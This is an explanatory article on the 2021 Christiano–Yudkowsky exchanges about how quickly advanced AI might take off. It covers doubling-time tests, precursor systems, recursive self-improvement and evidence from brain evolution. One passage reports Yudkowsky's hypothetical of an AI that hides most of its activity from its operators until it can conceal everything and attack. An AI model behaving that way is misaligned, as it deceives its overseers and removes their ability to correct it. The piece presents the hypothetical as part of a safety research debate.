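# Continuous trends or abrupt precedents: the 2021 Christiano–Yudkowsky exchanges on AI takeoff

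## What were the 2021 exchanges about?

In autumn 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research how to keep advanced artificial intelligence under human control, argued in a series of online chats about how suddenly such AI would arrive. Christiano expected AI to remake the economy over several years before anyone built a system far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky expected the economy to look much as usual until such a system appeared, and events to move extremely fast after that. They were arguing about what people in the field call the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it.

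The length of that stretch affects how well people can prepare. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's April 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that years of visible change would let researchers test AIs slightly weaker than humans and let governments see what is coming. Without warning, safety methods would have to exist in advance and work without trial and error. Christiano still did not think a gradual arrival would be safe. However fast AI arrived, he worried about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

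### The people and the logs

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep AI safe once it is smarter than people. Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI and in 2021 was running his own nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman also took a large part. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and had written a long forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, based on comparisons with biological brains. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Shulman as a member of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford.

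The participants typed the conversations on Discord, a chat service. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted them, and in *2021 MIRI Conversations* he credits Matthew Graves with much of the formatting. MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". People talk past each other, quote figures from memory and stop because someone needs to sleep. The numbers in the logs are often off-the-cuff guesses and deserve little weight.

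Six of the logs bear on takeoff.

| Conversation, 2021 | Main speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 September | Yudkowsky, Christiano | Yudkowsky's running commentary on a 2018 essay by Christiano, then a live argument |
| 20–21 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | What each view predicts; computing power against new designs |
| 21–22 September | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Extending trend lines; AI's economic effects |
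| 22–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Whether early prototypes have little impact; concrete predictions |
| 23 September–2 October | Several participants | How to forecast technology in general |
| 19 October–27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; the evolution of human intelligence |

MIRI published the opening log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), on 22 November 2021. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021) came out three days later, and Shulman and Yudkowsky (2021) on 4 December. The other three logs followed over the winter. Rohin Shah, Beth Barnes, Richard Ngo and Holden Karnofsky, who all work on AI safety or its funding, added comments to the last log, which was between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

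### The essay and the four-year doubling test

The dispute started with "Takeoff Speeds", an essay Christiano posted on his blog in February 2018. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to respond to it, and on the afternoon of 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky began typing objections as he read it. Christiano joined him that night.

Christiano argued in the essay that weaker AI will have radically changed the world before anyone builds the most powerful kind. He reasoned that somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention a little earlier, and that this version usually does nearly as much. To make the claim checkable, he tied it to world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one.

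Output that doubles in *n* years grows each year by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*n*, so a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year and a one-year doubling means 100%. The corresponding rates in the companion prediction are about 9% and 41%. When the two men compared figures in September 2021, Yudkowsky recalled current world growth as 5%, and Christiano, after checking Wikipedia, put it at 3–4%. At 3–4%, output takes between 18 and 23 years to double. Christiano was therefore predicting that growth would average around five times its usual rate for four years, all before the year in which output doubles. Growth could vary within those four years, and successive rates of 10, 15, 20 and 33% would satisfy the prediction.

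A takeoff is "slow" in Christiano's sense, or "soft" in other people's terms, if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. If the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is "fast", or "hard". Yudkowsky accepted this test on the condition that an AI taking apart the solar system in a few days counts as a one-year doubling. On that reading, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first.

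The same rule works on any scale, since it only requires a doubling to follow one that took up to four times as long. Daniel Kokotajlo applied it to historical estimates for AI Impacts, a project that studies past technologies to forecast AI, and the medieval figures were fiddly to classify. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years immediately before. An earlier 1,200-year window, ending in 1200, does contain a doubling, so on a strict reading the slower doubling still came first and the case fits the rule. The two windows give different results because output fell between 1100 and 1300.

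### Why "slow" can mean "sooner"

The word "slow" has caused a lot of confusion. Christiano pointed out in the essay that the two camps mostly agree about life after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but disagree about the period before it. Those who hold the fast view expect that period to be fairly ordinary, while those who hold the slow view expect it to be full of upheaval already. A slow takeoff therefore means, in Christiano's phrase, that "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner."

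Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous. "Sooner" is right only if both camps expect superintelligence on the same date, but in his experience people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect everything to happen later. Suppose that superintelligence arrives in 2035 with little before it on the fast path, and in 2050 after ten years of upheaval on the slow path. The slow path's effects start longer before superintelligence, but they still begin in 2040, five years after the fast path has ended. In the opening log of his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that a correct graph would show the slow line starting a little before the fast one peaks, and peaking after it.

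He has a point about dates, but it concerns what the two camps believed in 2021. The doubling test doesn't require a slow takeoff to finish later, and it might well finish earlier. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, leans weakly towards earlier, because in a smooth takeoff people use AI to improve AI from early on, whereas in a sharp one they do so in earnest only near the end. Raemon wanted the field to replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", but the older words have stuck. They are best read as labels for which doubling comes first.

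### A curve without jumps can still be steep

"Continuous" is a different idea from "slow", though people often conflate them. Loosely speaking, a curve is continuous if it has no jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the usual working definition of a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as widely capable as a person.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years it would have taken to get there at the earlier rate of progress, so an invention that delivers ten years' worth of improvement overnight is a ten-year discontinuity.

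A continuous curve can still be very steep. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares it to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. He was reviewing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes, without any jump, from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

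A calculation from Christiano's later reply to the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how a smooth curve can fail his own test. If AI is a perfect substitute for human work, world output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output, *a*, grows by a factor *g* each year, total output goes from 1 + *a* to 1 + *ga* in a year. It first doubles within a year when *a* reaches 1/(*g* − 2).

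Christiano took the case where AI output triples every year. With *g* = 3, the one-year doubling begins when *a* = 1, that is, when AI produces as much as all humans together. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81, so the total grew from 1.01 to 2 over the four years. That is just short of doubling, but ordinary growth in the human part makes up the difference, so the takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, which is also exponential growth, the same formula gives *a* = 1/8. The one-year doubling then begins when AI has added only about 12% to the world economy. No four-year doubling has happened by that point, so the takeoff is fast.

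Real economies are more complicated than this, and Christiano thought most of the complications would make takeoff slower. For example, people and AIs complement each other, so they produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. Still, the boundary at threefold growth is close to rates he considered realistic. In the same reply, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%, but said almost all of that probability was now in scenarios close to the boundary. His probability of a very abrupt takeoff had fallen below 10%.

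### What each man expected

In 2021 Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in one industry after another. Bad coding assistants would give way to slightly less bad ones, which would speed up programming a great deal well before any catastrophe. According to MIRI's summary, he thought the essential technology already existed in systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and that the coming decades would mostly involve scaling it up with more computing power. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

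Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far off it was, and that the world would be surprised when somebody found out how. His main forecast in Yudkowsky and Christiano was that the world economy would keep growing by about 5% a year until, with no build-up, "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Economists would never measure the explosive growth that Christiano's essay attributed to the fast view, because the AI would bypass the human economy instead of speeding it up.

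Yudkowsky expected impressive AI prototypes, but he doubted that they would show up in world output, partly because of regulation. He thought an AI company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for permission to sell it when the world ended. In the second log, he argued more generally to Christiano and colleagues that world output is the sum of more little things than almost any other measure, and that production has so many bottlenecks that a leap in one component barely moves the total. So he expected a smooth economic curve as well, right up to the end.

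Both men also expected AI to help build better AI. Yudkowsky calls the extreme form "foom", in which an AI improves itself, the improved version makes the next improvement faster, and so on until it has left human abilities far behind. Christiano accepted the loop but disputed its starting speed. At some point, he said, AI will make the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals keep halving, all the later doublings fit within a year. But he expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and at that point its impact would take roughly a year to double. He saw no reason why AI would do almost nothing for research until it could double its own abilities in seconds.

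Yudkowsky did not believe that "about as fast as human researchers" described anything measurable. He conceded that a mediocre self-improver would come before a great one, but said the gap might be a month or an hour.

In 2008, Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution to take decades, like the Industrial Revolution. He treated Christiano's essay as a repeat of that argument.

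Since nobody had watched an AI takeoff, Christiano and Yudkowsky both argued from past cases. Forecasters call the past cases they compare a new one with its reference class, and the choice of class can settle the forecast by itself. Christiano compared AI with early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, cars, trains and solar panels, and he understood Yudkowsky to be comparing it with nuclear weapons. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky would instead say that AI would be like all the historical technologies, and that this was exactly why there would be a hard takeoff. Alexander's blog parodies the kind of dispute this can lead to with the arguments that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger. The blog's old name for such disputes is "reference class tennis".

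## Why did Christiano expect AI to follow continuous trends?

Christiano's list of comparisons rested on the argument from "Takeoff Speeds" that a slightly worse version of an invention comes first and does nearly as much. He thought this pattern had held nearly everywhere in history, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. His additions in the 2021 logs were mostly about timing, particularly why the worse version should arrive years rather than days before the good one.

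### The slightly worse AI

Christiano expected investors to fund weaker versions of a technology before a stronger one arrived. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AGI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, he argued, somebody else could have raised half as much and trained a weaker system that still transformed the world. That investor would have had six months of enormous profits before the larger project started, so the smaller one would almost certainly have been worth funding. He applied the same reasoning to conquest, since whoever spent less but acted earlier would gain a large military advantage and could use it to take the latecomer's property. Repeating the argument gives a chain of systems, each a bit weaker and cheaper than the next, and each already changing the world when its successor arrives.

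Christiano used this reasoning against one proposed source of a jump after another. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in the opening log.

| Proposed source of a jump | Christiano's answer | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AGI appears as a by-product of other work | People will see it coming and invest heavily | He never expected a by-product; a deliberate AGI project will do it |
| AI crosses a threshold of generality, after which it can learn anything given time | Designers want generality, so they will reach it early, while AI is still weak | Plausible, but it doesn't follow that the remaining steps take years |
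| People can deploy powerful AI much faster than ordinary AI | AI of middling power will take a middling time to deploy | Most of the delay comes from regulation and slow adoption |
| Removing the last human from a process removes a bottleneck | By then the humans will be adding only a little | Cars did not replace horses that way, nor did Go programs replace people |

Yudkowsky's main objection was that systems with similar designs need not have similar effects. He argued that an earlier system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the later system's intelligence, or even 10% of its effect on the world. He asked where to find the earlier firm that shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached a tenth of Amazon's market value. He asked the same about a cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas. He also gave the example of chimpanzees,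 which have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less effect on the world than humans.

Christiano replied that he had no strong view about how much of the technology an earlier system would contain, but he claimed that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the world-ending prototype. Amazon is a poor counterexample because market value measures which company won. A rival might have served customers 95% as well and still lost nearly all of them.

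Another of Yudkowsky's examples is harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything and attack, so a small gain in ability completely changes what happens.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the investor with the half-price system could profit from it. The owner could get close to the full benefit only by controlling the AI while it worked at the limit of its abilities, and Yudkowsky expected alignment to be far too poor for that. He accepted that somebody might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months, but that would not double world output, and he thought everyone would still die afterwards.

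The precursor argument alone implies only that a weaker, somewhat profitable AI will come first. To predict years of upheaval, Christiano also needed a reason to expect a long gap between that system and the stronger one. His reason was the amount of money and the number of people involved.

### Why crowded fields seldom jump

Christiano accepted that technologies sometimes jump, but he expected jumps mainly in fields where few people work. In a neglected field, nobody has made the easy improvements yet, so the first well-funded team can make them all at once. After thousands of people have searched for years, mostly small improvements remain, and these add up to fairly steady progress. He agreed that he and Yudkowsky differed over whether AGI would be more like an "innovation", a new device from one small group, or an "industry", a large, well-funded field that advances through many small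 gains. Innovations usually work too badly at first to matter much, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, and by the time they do matter they have attracted enough money to become industries.

Christiano expected AI to follow continuous trends because he saw a strong regularity in technology: making something valuable takes a lot of work. He also believed, a little less firmly, that larger returns draw in more people. Either one makes it unlikely that a small team will stumble on something enormously valuable with little effort.

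Shulman supported Christiano by appealing to the law of large numbers. He argued that progress so far, including in computer science, has been spread across enough discoveries that the contributions of thousands or millions of people average out. Shulman expected wild acceleration once AI began improving AI, but he said it would be a "separate, additional miracle" if a single algorithm also produced a huge leap at exactly that moment.

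Christiano roughly estimated how much the gains from single ideas shrink as a field becomes more crowded. Going by the original 2017 paper on the transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT-3, he reckoned that the design had been worth about a 100-fold increase in computing power on English–German translation and about a 10-fold increase on English–French. He guessed that by 2021 no new idea in machine translation would be worth a factor of 10. He also guessed that gains in other fields would fall below that level once those fields were as crowded, and that for tasks that could transform the world the factor would be under 2. He admitted to knowing very little about machine translation, so the predicted decline matters more than the specific numbers. Yudkowsky disagreed about the decline too, and expected more gains as large as the transformer's.

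The same reasoning applies to Christiano's historical comparisons, which also included rockets, factories and genome sequencing. In these fields, many people were trying to improve something they cared about. Cotra used aviation to explain that Christiano's view covers measures such as the cost of travelling a mile, which many people work to reduce, but not the height a machine can fly, which hardly anyone was trying to raise before the first aeroplane. Christiano expected the usefulness of AI to rise steadily because AI companies will be trying to make their systems useful. He gave the comparison with chimpanzees little weight because evolution did not select them for usefulness.

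He applied the rule to Codex, a model OpenAI had just released that writes computer code. He guessed that its value would climb quickly to something below $10 million a year and then double annually. At that rate, $10 million would grow to about $10 billion in ten years without a surprising jump in any single year. He would be surprised by a product worth far more than the cost of the research that went into it, but even a tenfold return would not surprise him if somebody had picked the example because it succeeded.

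All this depends on how broadly one defines a field. Yudkowsky pointed out that companies were already spending billions on better software before DeepMind built its Go program AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with a big company's chips was trying to build a similar system. The world might likewise spend a trillion dollars on AI research while the decisive prototype is developed outside the main lines of work. One reader of the exchange similarly noted that startups regularly beat large companies in well-funded fields.

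Christiano answered that startups making rapid, unpredictable technical progress account for a very small share of all technological progress. He said Go programs had jumped in ability when a large lab replaced individual programmers, and that it wouldn't take trillions of dollars of investment to rule out such a jump. That is a fair answer about Go, but total spending is weak evidence against jumps unless the money reaches the area where a jump would happen.

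### Deep learning as an industry

Christiano thought that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, already looked like "an absolutely stereotypical industry" that had gone through its innovation phase. He saw AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, as a prototype that changed people's minds very quickly. Since then, budgets had grown and the surprises had become smaller. A typical new idea now improved results about as much as making the model modestly larger. In translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, he saw long, slow progress with no big jumps. The roadmap was less clear than in semiconductors, but he attributed this to the field still being smaller.

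Even the transformer looked less exceptional to Christiano by 2021. He believed that the LSTM, an older design, would need only about three times as much computing power to match it on language modelling if researchers tuned the LSTM with current methods. Yudkowsky had not examined this figure in detail and was sceptical of it. He also denied that anybody had a roadmap to AGI, and asked whether Christiano's included a date.

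If progress is this regular, one can forecast it by measuring it. OpenAI had found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition halved in a little over a year. Christiano's method was to measure how much progress a given amount of effort produced, estimate future effort, and extend the trend. He thought trend extrapolation had done extraordinarily well compared with other kinds of forecasting. To judge a prediction quickly, he would ask whether it extended a trend and how far ahead.

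Yudkowsky offered the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast as a counterexample. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky granted that the projection for computing power had held up, but argued that the arrival of humanlike AI also depended on progress in algorithms, which Moravec had left out. Christiano read the book as pointing to human-level AI around 2030, which would make Moravec one of the more accurate forecasters of his time. He conceded, though, that it made little sense to base the forecast on when such a computer would become cheap.

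The example weakens forecasts based on hardware more than Christiano's. He wanted to extrapolate trends in what AI could do, which already include the effect of better algorithms. He still had to assume that those trends would continue once AI began doing the research.

### When AI overtakes its makers

Progress seems most likely to depart from a smooth curve when AI does AI research. Christiano replied with the crossover argument, that AI would be working at about the speed of human researchers when it overtook them.

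As a simplified example, suppose human researchers alone would double AI's abilities every year, and AI adds its own research effort, which doubles whenever its abilities do. When AI contributes half as much effort as the humans, progress is 1.5 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 12/1.5 = 8 months.

| AI's research effort compared with humans' | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|
| One-eighth | 10.7 months |
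| One-quarter | 9.6 months |
| One-half | 8 months |
| Equal | 6 months |
| Double | 4 months |
| Four times | 2.4 months |
| Eight times | 1.3 months |

Christiano's own, rougher sequence put four one-year doublings before the six-month and three-month ones. Both versions end in an explosion, but it doesn't start at full speed. On the figures in the table, all the doublings after the point of equality together take about 15 months.

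He also made this argument in terms of how long an AI would need to foom without human help. If one system can foom in a day, he said, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, and it would have foomed first. He guessed that the time required halves every year. Going from thirty days to one takes about five halvings, so the month-long system would come about five years before the day-long one.

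Suppose that today's best system would need four years to finish. A two-year system available a year from now would finish in three years, and so would a one-year system available in two years. A six-month system available in three years would finish half a year later than those two. The first to finish would therefore be a system that takes a year or two. Christiano also thought that humans and AI together would outperform AI alone, which would make the acceleration come sooner.

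Tom Davidson's later model is similar. As Alexander describes it on Astral Codex Ten, early systems such as Codex speed up AI research a little, intermediate ones speed it up more, and nearly human ones do the vast majority of the research, which shortens the last stages the most. Alexander contrasts this with a world in which one key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond.

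Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. He disagreed that it would clearly come more than two years before, which is about the head start the slower system needs to finish first. Christiano guessed that the time an AI needs to foom would halve each year, which would make the head start about 13 years.

Cotra suggested that the disagreement came from different expectations about how long an AI system would need to foom, or improve itself explosively. Early systems can never foom, but at some point the time required drops from infinity to a finite number. She thought Christiano expected that first number to be large and then shrink, while Yudkowsky expected it to be fairly small already. Yudkowsky said GPT-3 would not foom even if it had a billion times as long to think as systems built thirty years later. Christiano agreed that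 GPT-3 would just go on producing web pages, but said that being smart enough to foom was separate from having that goal. The smooth curve in Christiano's argument starts from the first finite number, which nobody had measured.

Christiano accepted that a rapid increase in spending could make takeoff faster. If self-improvement turned out to be like Go, the field could grow within a few years from a few individuals to a $10 billion effort at Google, and the first doubling could then take less than a year. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent $100 billion in total on AI research to spending $1 trillion in a single year. He estimated that developing transformative AI would cost around $10 trillion in total, including chips and data centres, and said that a lower cost would make a fast takeoff more likely.

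### Does the right path have to be common knowledge?

The day after the first conversation, Yudkowsky added an objection based on the idea of "secrets" in the investor Peter Thiel's book *Zero to One*, which the later essay *miri conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* also discusses. Secrets in this sense are things that people could know but few yet do. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's forecast left no room for secrets about AGI. It required, he argued, that nobody spend $1 billion on the key path before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. For that to hold, many powerful investors would have to know the right path, know what it was worth, and be free to act.

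Yudkowsky said this described a saner planet than Earth. On such a planet, somebody would have worked out the profits from fast vaccines and had mRNA factories ready before Covid-19. On Earth, he thought, even financial markets reacted late. He had been reading about the troubled Chinese property company Evergrande for several weeks before the sharp falls of September 2021. Christiano replied that the market had dropped 1.5% in a few days after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings closer to Evergrande.

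Christiano's view allowed for secrets. Bensinger suggested that, on this view, everyone knows where the treasure is but leaves it in the ground because they also know it won't make them rich, so the person who digs it up doesn't transform the world. Christiano replied that the Wright brothers probably did know a few things others didn't, but that it was "pretty rare to find small ideas" that had big impacts without much further work.

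Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but he meant work by 20 or even 200 people, and he thought core research teams often stop scaling well at around 50. To reach Christiano's conclusion, one must also assume that the final system costs something like $100 billion, that several groups will each have spent $10 billion before then, and that $10 billion already buys much of the benefit. Yudkowsky could imagine that the path to AGI was straightforward and crowded with investors, but he wanted to know how Christiano could be sure of this in advance.

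A reply to the post *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* offers a version of the precursor argument that relies less on shared knowledge. Even if AGI comes from methods very different from today's language models, those methods will probably be inefficient at first and need enormous computing power. So more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip, somebody with a much bigger cluster should be able to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The commenter acknowledged that this depends on how hard it is to scale up a method compared with improving it. It also requires whoever discovers the method to get a big cluster before refining it, and a small, secretive group might not.

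### Would anyone be allowed to make the profits?

The investor in Christiano's half-price AI makes money only if customers can legally buy what it produces, and Yudkowsky thought they mostly couldn't. He thought cleverness was rewarded in the modern economy only when there was enough of it to get around the bureaucracy. Companies could already design a vaccine in a day but then had to wait years for permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would gain them little. He also thought that regulation accounted for most of the cost of aeroplanes and medical technology, and that building houses was largely illegal. In his view, a self-driving car that could handle 99% of situations was almost worthless unless somebody built new, fenced-off cities for it, which nobody would be able to do.

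Christiano answered that he had other industries in mind, namely factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He said no one expected housing or healthcare to lead explosive growth, because they are slow to change and have little effect on the rest of the economy. Some governments might block new construction, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. Yudkowsky replied that governments can all make the same mistake, as the entire developed world does in rejecting open borders.

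Cotra cited Google's existing use of machine learning to divide work among its own chips as an example of AI that nobody had blocked. She expected firms to be free to use AI in chip design, manufacturing and shipping too. Yudkowsky thought the Google example would soon run out of room to grow, and guessed that even ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much. He conceded more about chip manufacturing, saying that if it could absorb much better AI without getting stuck elsewhere, it would play a much bigger part in a foom than he usually pictured. This could happen with little visible growth if the production of computing power started at 2.5% of the world economy and then quadrupled.

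Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the four-year doubling test, because world output includes houses and hospitals. It is much weaker against the crossover argument, because an AI company needs no customers to use its own models in its research, and in 2021 it needed no permit. Christiano expected computing hardware and software to make up 10–20% of the economy by the time AI was driving its own improvement, so he thought the effects would show up in output as well.

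Christiano accepted that his forecast could fail if people held AI back from research. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the work of journal editors. Christiano replied that his forecast was about the field's overall output, including any bottlenecks, and that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers kept the field from ever doubling in speed. He also thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities, and then one day became willing.

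## Which abrupt precedents did Yudkowsky cite, and how were they answered?

In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano asked people who expected a fast takeoff for their best historical examples. Yudkowsky listed several in the opening log, "Yudkowsky and Christiano", including humans and chimpanzees (listed twice), fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers, and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Elsewhere in the log he added the first nuclear pile and Bitcoin.

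The two men often disagreed about these cases because they had different kinds of jump in mind. A jump can be in technology, when somebody invents a part or principle that earlier devices lacked; in ability, when a device does something that earlier ones did far worse or not at all; or in effect, when the world changes abruptly as a result. Yudkowsky thought that a small change in design could cause a large change in ability, and that a small change in ability could cause a large change in effect. Christiano cared mostly about effects and about abilities that many people were paying to improve.

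| Case | Technology | Ability | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Disputed; perhaps mostly a larger brain | Very large jump | Enormous, but slow at first in human terms |
| First nuclear pile | More of the same materials | Jump: the reaction sustains itself | Almost none on the day |
| Atomic bomb | Jump | Jump in the power of one bomb | Disputed; smaller per dollar |
| Wright Flyer | New combination of known parts | Jump: controlled, powered flight with a pilot | Little for several years |
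| AlphaFold 2 | New combination of methods | Jump in accuracy | Large in biology, hard to see in the economy |
| Bitcoin | New combination of known ideas | Jump: digital money without an issuer | Little for several years |

### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived only six or seven million years ago, yet only humans have built nuclear plants. Natural selection had time to add only a few genes, so Yudkowsky concluded that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must be enough to make many new abilities possible at once. Selection favored human ancestors who were better at chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other. The resulting brain could also do metallurgy, though selection had never favored that skill.

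Christiano answered, drawing on his 2018 essay, that nothing had selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will aim for it. The essay argued that evolution gradually changes the traits it selects for, but that other traits can change very quickly.

He also argued that this explanation limits how much anyone should learn from the human case. Suppose you had given the explanation a 25% chance of being right beforehand, and would have expected a sudden jump in usefulness if it was. Then the jump had at least a 25% chance of happening even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. If intelligence normally improves in jumps, the chance was at most 100%. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the jump is on the second theory as on the first, is therefore at most four.

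Yudkowsky thought Christiano had shown only that things might go differently with AI. He agreed that progress should look somewhat different when engineers are aiming for general ability. He said GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games, already handled many tasks while thinking less deeply than a chimpanzee. But he argued that the human brain proves a design can master many new tasks at once, and that AI researchers might find such a design before shallower systems had much effect on the economy. He wanted Christiano to draw the curve he expected relating investment to ability, as Yudkowsky had tried to do in his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics".

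Christiano explains why chimpanzees were useless, but he doesn't show that a useful intermediate design exists. Yudkowsky shows that capability rises steeply at some point, but AI developers might still move through that stretch slowly.

### Was it brain size?

A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If size explains most of the difference in ability, human intelligence came largely from enlarging an existing design, much as AI companies enlarge their models, and the gains should be fairly predictable. If new circuitry explains it, AI may still need a comparable invention. Cotra raised this question on 21 September in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky agreed that if size explained most of the difference, intelligence would be less scary and his views on takeoff would change.

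Yudkowsky used large animals as evidence that brain size alone does not explain human intelligence. Elephant brains are three to four times as heavy as ours, according to a figure he looked up. Large dinosaurs could have supported big brains even more easily than early humans, because a given amount of brain tissue uses a smaller share of a large animal's energy. If size alone produced intelligence, and intelligence helped animals survive, dinosaurs should have become intelligent first. Yudkowsky concluded that human ancestors had better neural algorithms, which made each extra connection between nerve cells more valuable. He had no calculation ready when Cotra asked for one.

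Christiano guessed that the difference between chimpanzees and humans was mostly size or neuron count. Elephants need big brains to run big bodies, he said, and evolution doesn't produce every trait an animal could support. Birds, for instance, get more intelligence per unit of energy than primates do. He added that brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both birds and primates, so whatever made larger brains worthwhile existed well before humans and chimpanzees separated. He thought elephants would probably have become smart within 100 million years and dinosaurs within several hundred million, if primates hadn't done so first.

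In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman began with figures on animal brains. He said an elephant's brain has about 2.5 times the mass of a human's and three times as many neurons. But 98% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which seems to be largely used for fine movement and probably controls the trunk. The human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's, although the elephant's weighs twice as much. So elephants are weak evidence against the view that neuron count matters most.

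Shulman also cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that brain mass is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. Ten times as many neurons would make a rodent's brain about 40 times heavier, but a primate's about 13 times heavier. He took this as evidence that primates had gained better hardware, in the form of more tightly packed neurons.

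The puzzle about large animals is not fully resolved, though. Shulman guessed that intelligence might benefit an elephant 4 to 10 times less than it benefits an animal like us, partly because elephants have no hands. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, and energy use rises roughly with the ¾ power of body mass, so an elephant uses about 16 times as much energy. A human-sized brain would therefore take up a sixteenth of the share of an elephant's energy that it does of a person's. On those numbers, extra intelligence still seems worth the energy for elephants. Dinosaurs are easier to explain if they were cold-blooded, because they would then have had about a tenth of the energy of a mammal their size. Shulman said he had long shared Yudkowsky's worry and still didn't find the explanations fully satisfying.

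### The argument from differences between people

Christiano had another reason to think brain size was important. People with larger brains do slightly better on cognitive tests, on average. When he extended this relationship down to the size of a chimpanzee's brain, he got a score about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40. He had previously thought chimpanzees were much less intelligent than this kind of extrapolation would suggest, but he had changed his mind.

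He did not show his working, but Shulman's figures give about the same number. Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4, after correcting for errors in the tests. One standard deviation of adult brain volume is roughly 10%. Tripling a brain's size takes about 11.5 successive increases of 10%, and 11.5 × 0.35 is about 4.0.

That is a very long extrapolation, since no healthy adult has a brain 11 standard deviations smaller than average. The answer also depends on whether one measures the gap in successive percentage changes or in volume. In volume, a brain two-thirds smaller than average is only 6.7 standard deviations below average. The same correlation then predicts a drop of 2.3 standard deviations in ability, to an IQ of about 65, so circuitry would have to account for more of the difference.

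Yudkowsky objected to the comparison because many people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains, so they don't show what a healthy but smaller human brain would be like. Christiano accepted the general point and said he probably just had more respect for chimpanzees. Shulman, who leaned towards brain size as the explanation, acknowledged that brain volume accounted for only a minority of the genetic influences on cognitive ability. He thought that experience, attention and the length of childhood might explain some of the rest, much as AI models depend on their training as well as their size. A later critique, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, also favours size and doubts that changes in the proportions of brain regions were the main difference. Yudkowsky had cited such a change as evidence, saying that the prefrontal cortex had grown twice as fast as the rest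 of the brain.

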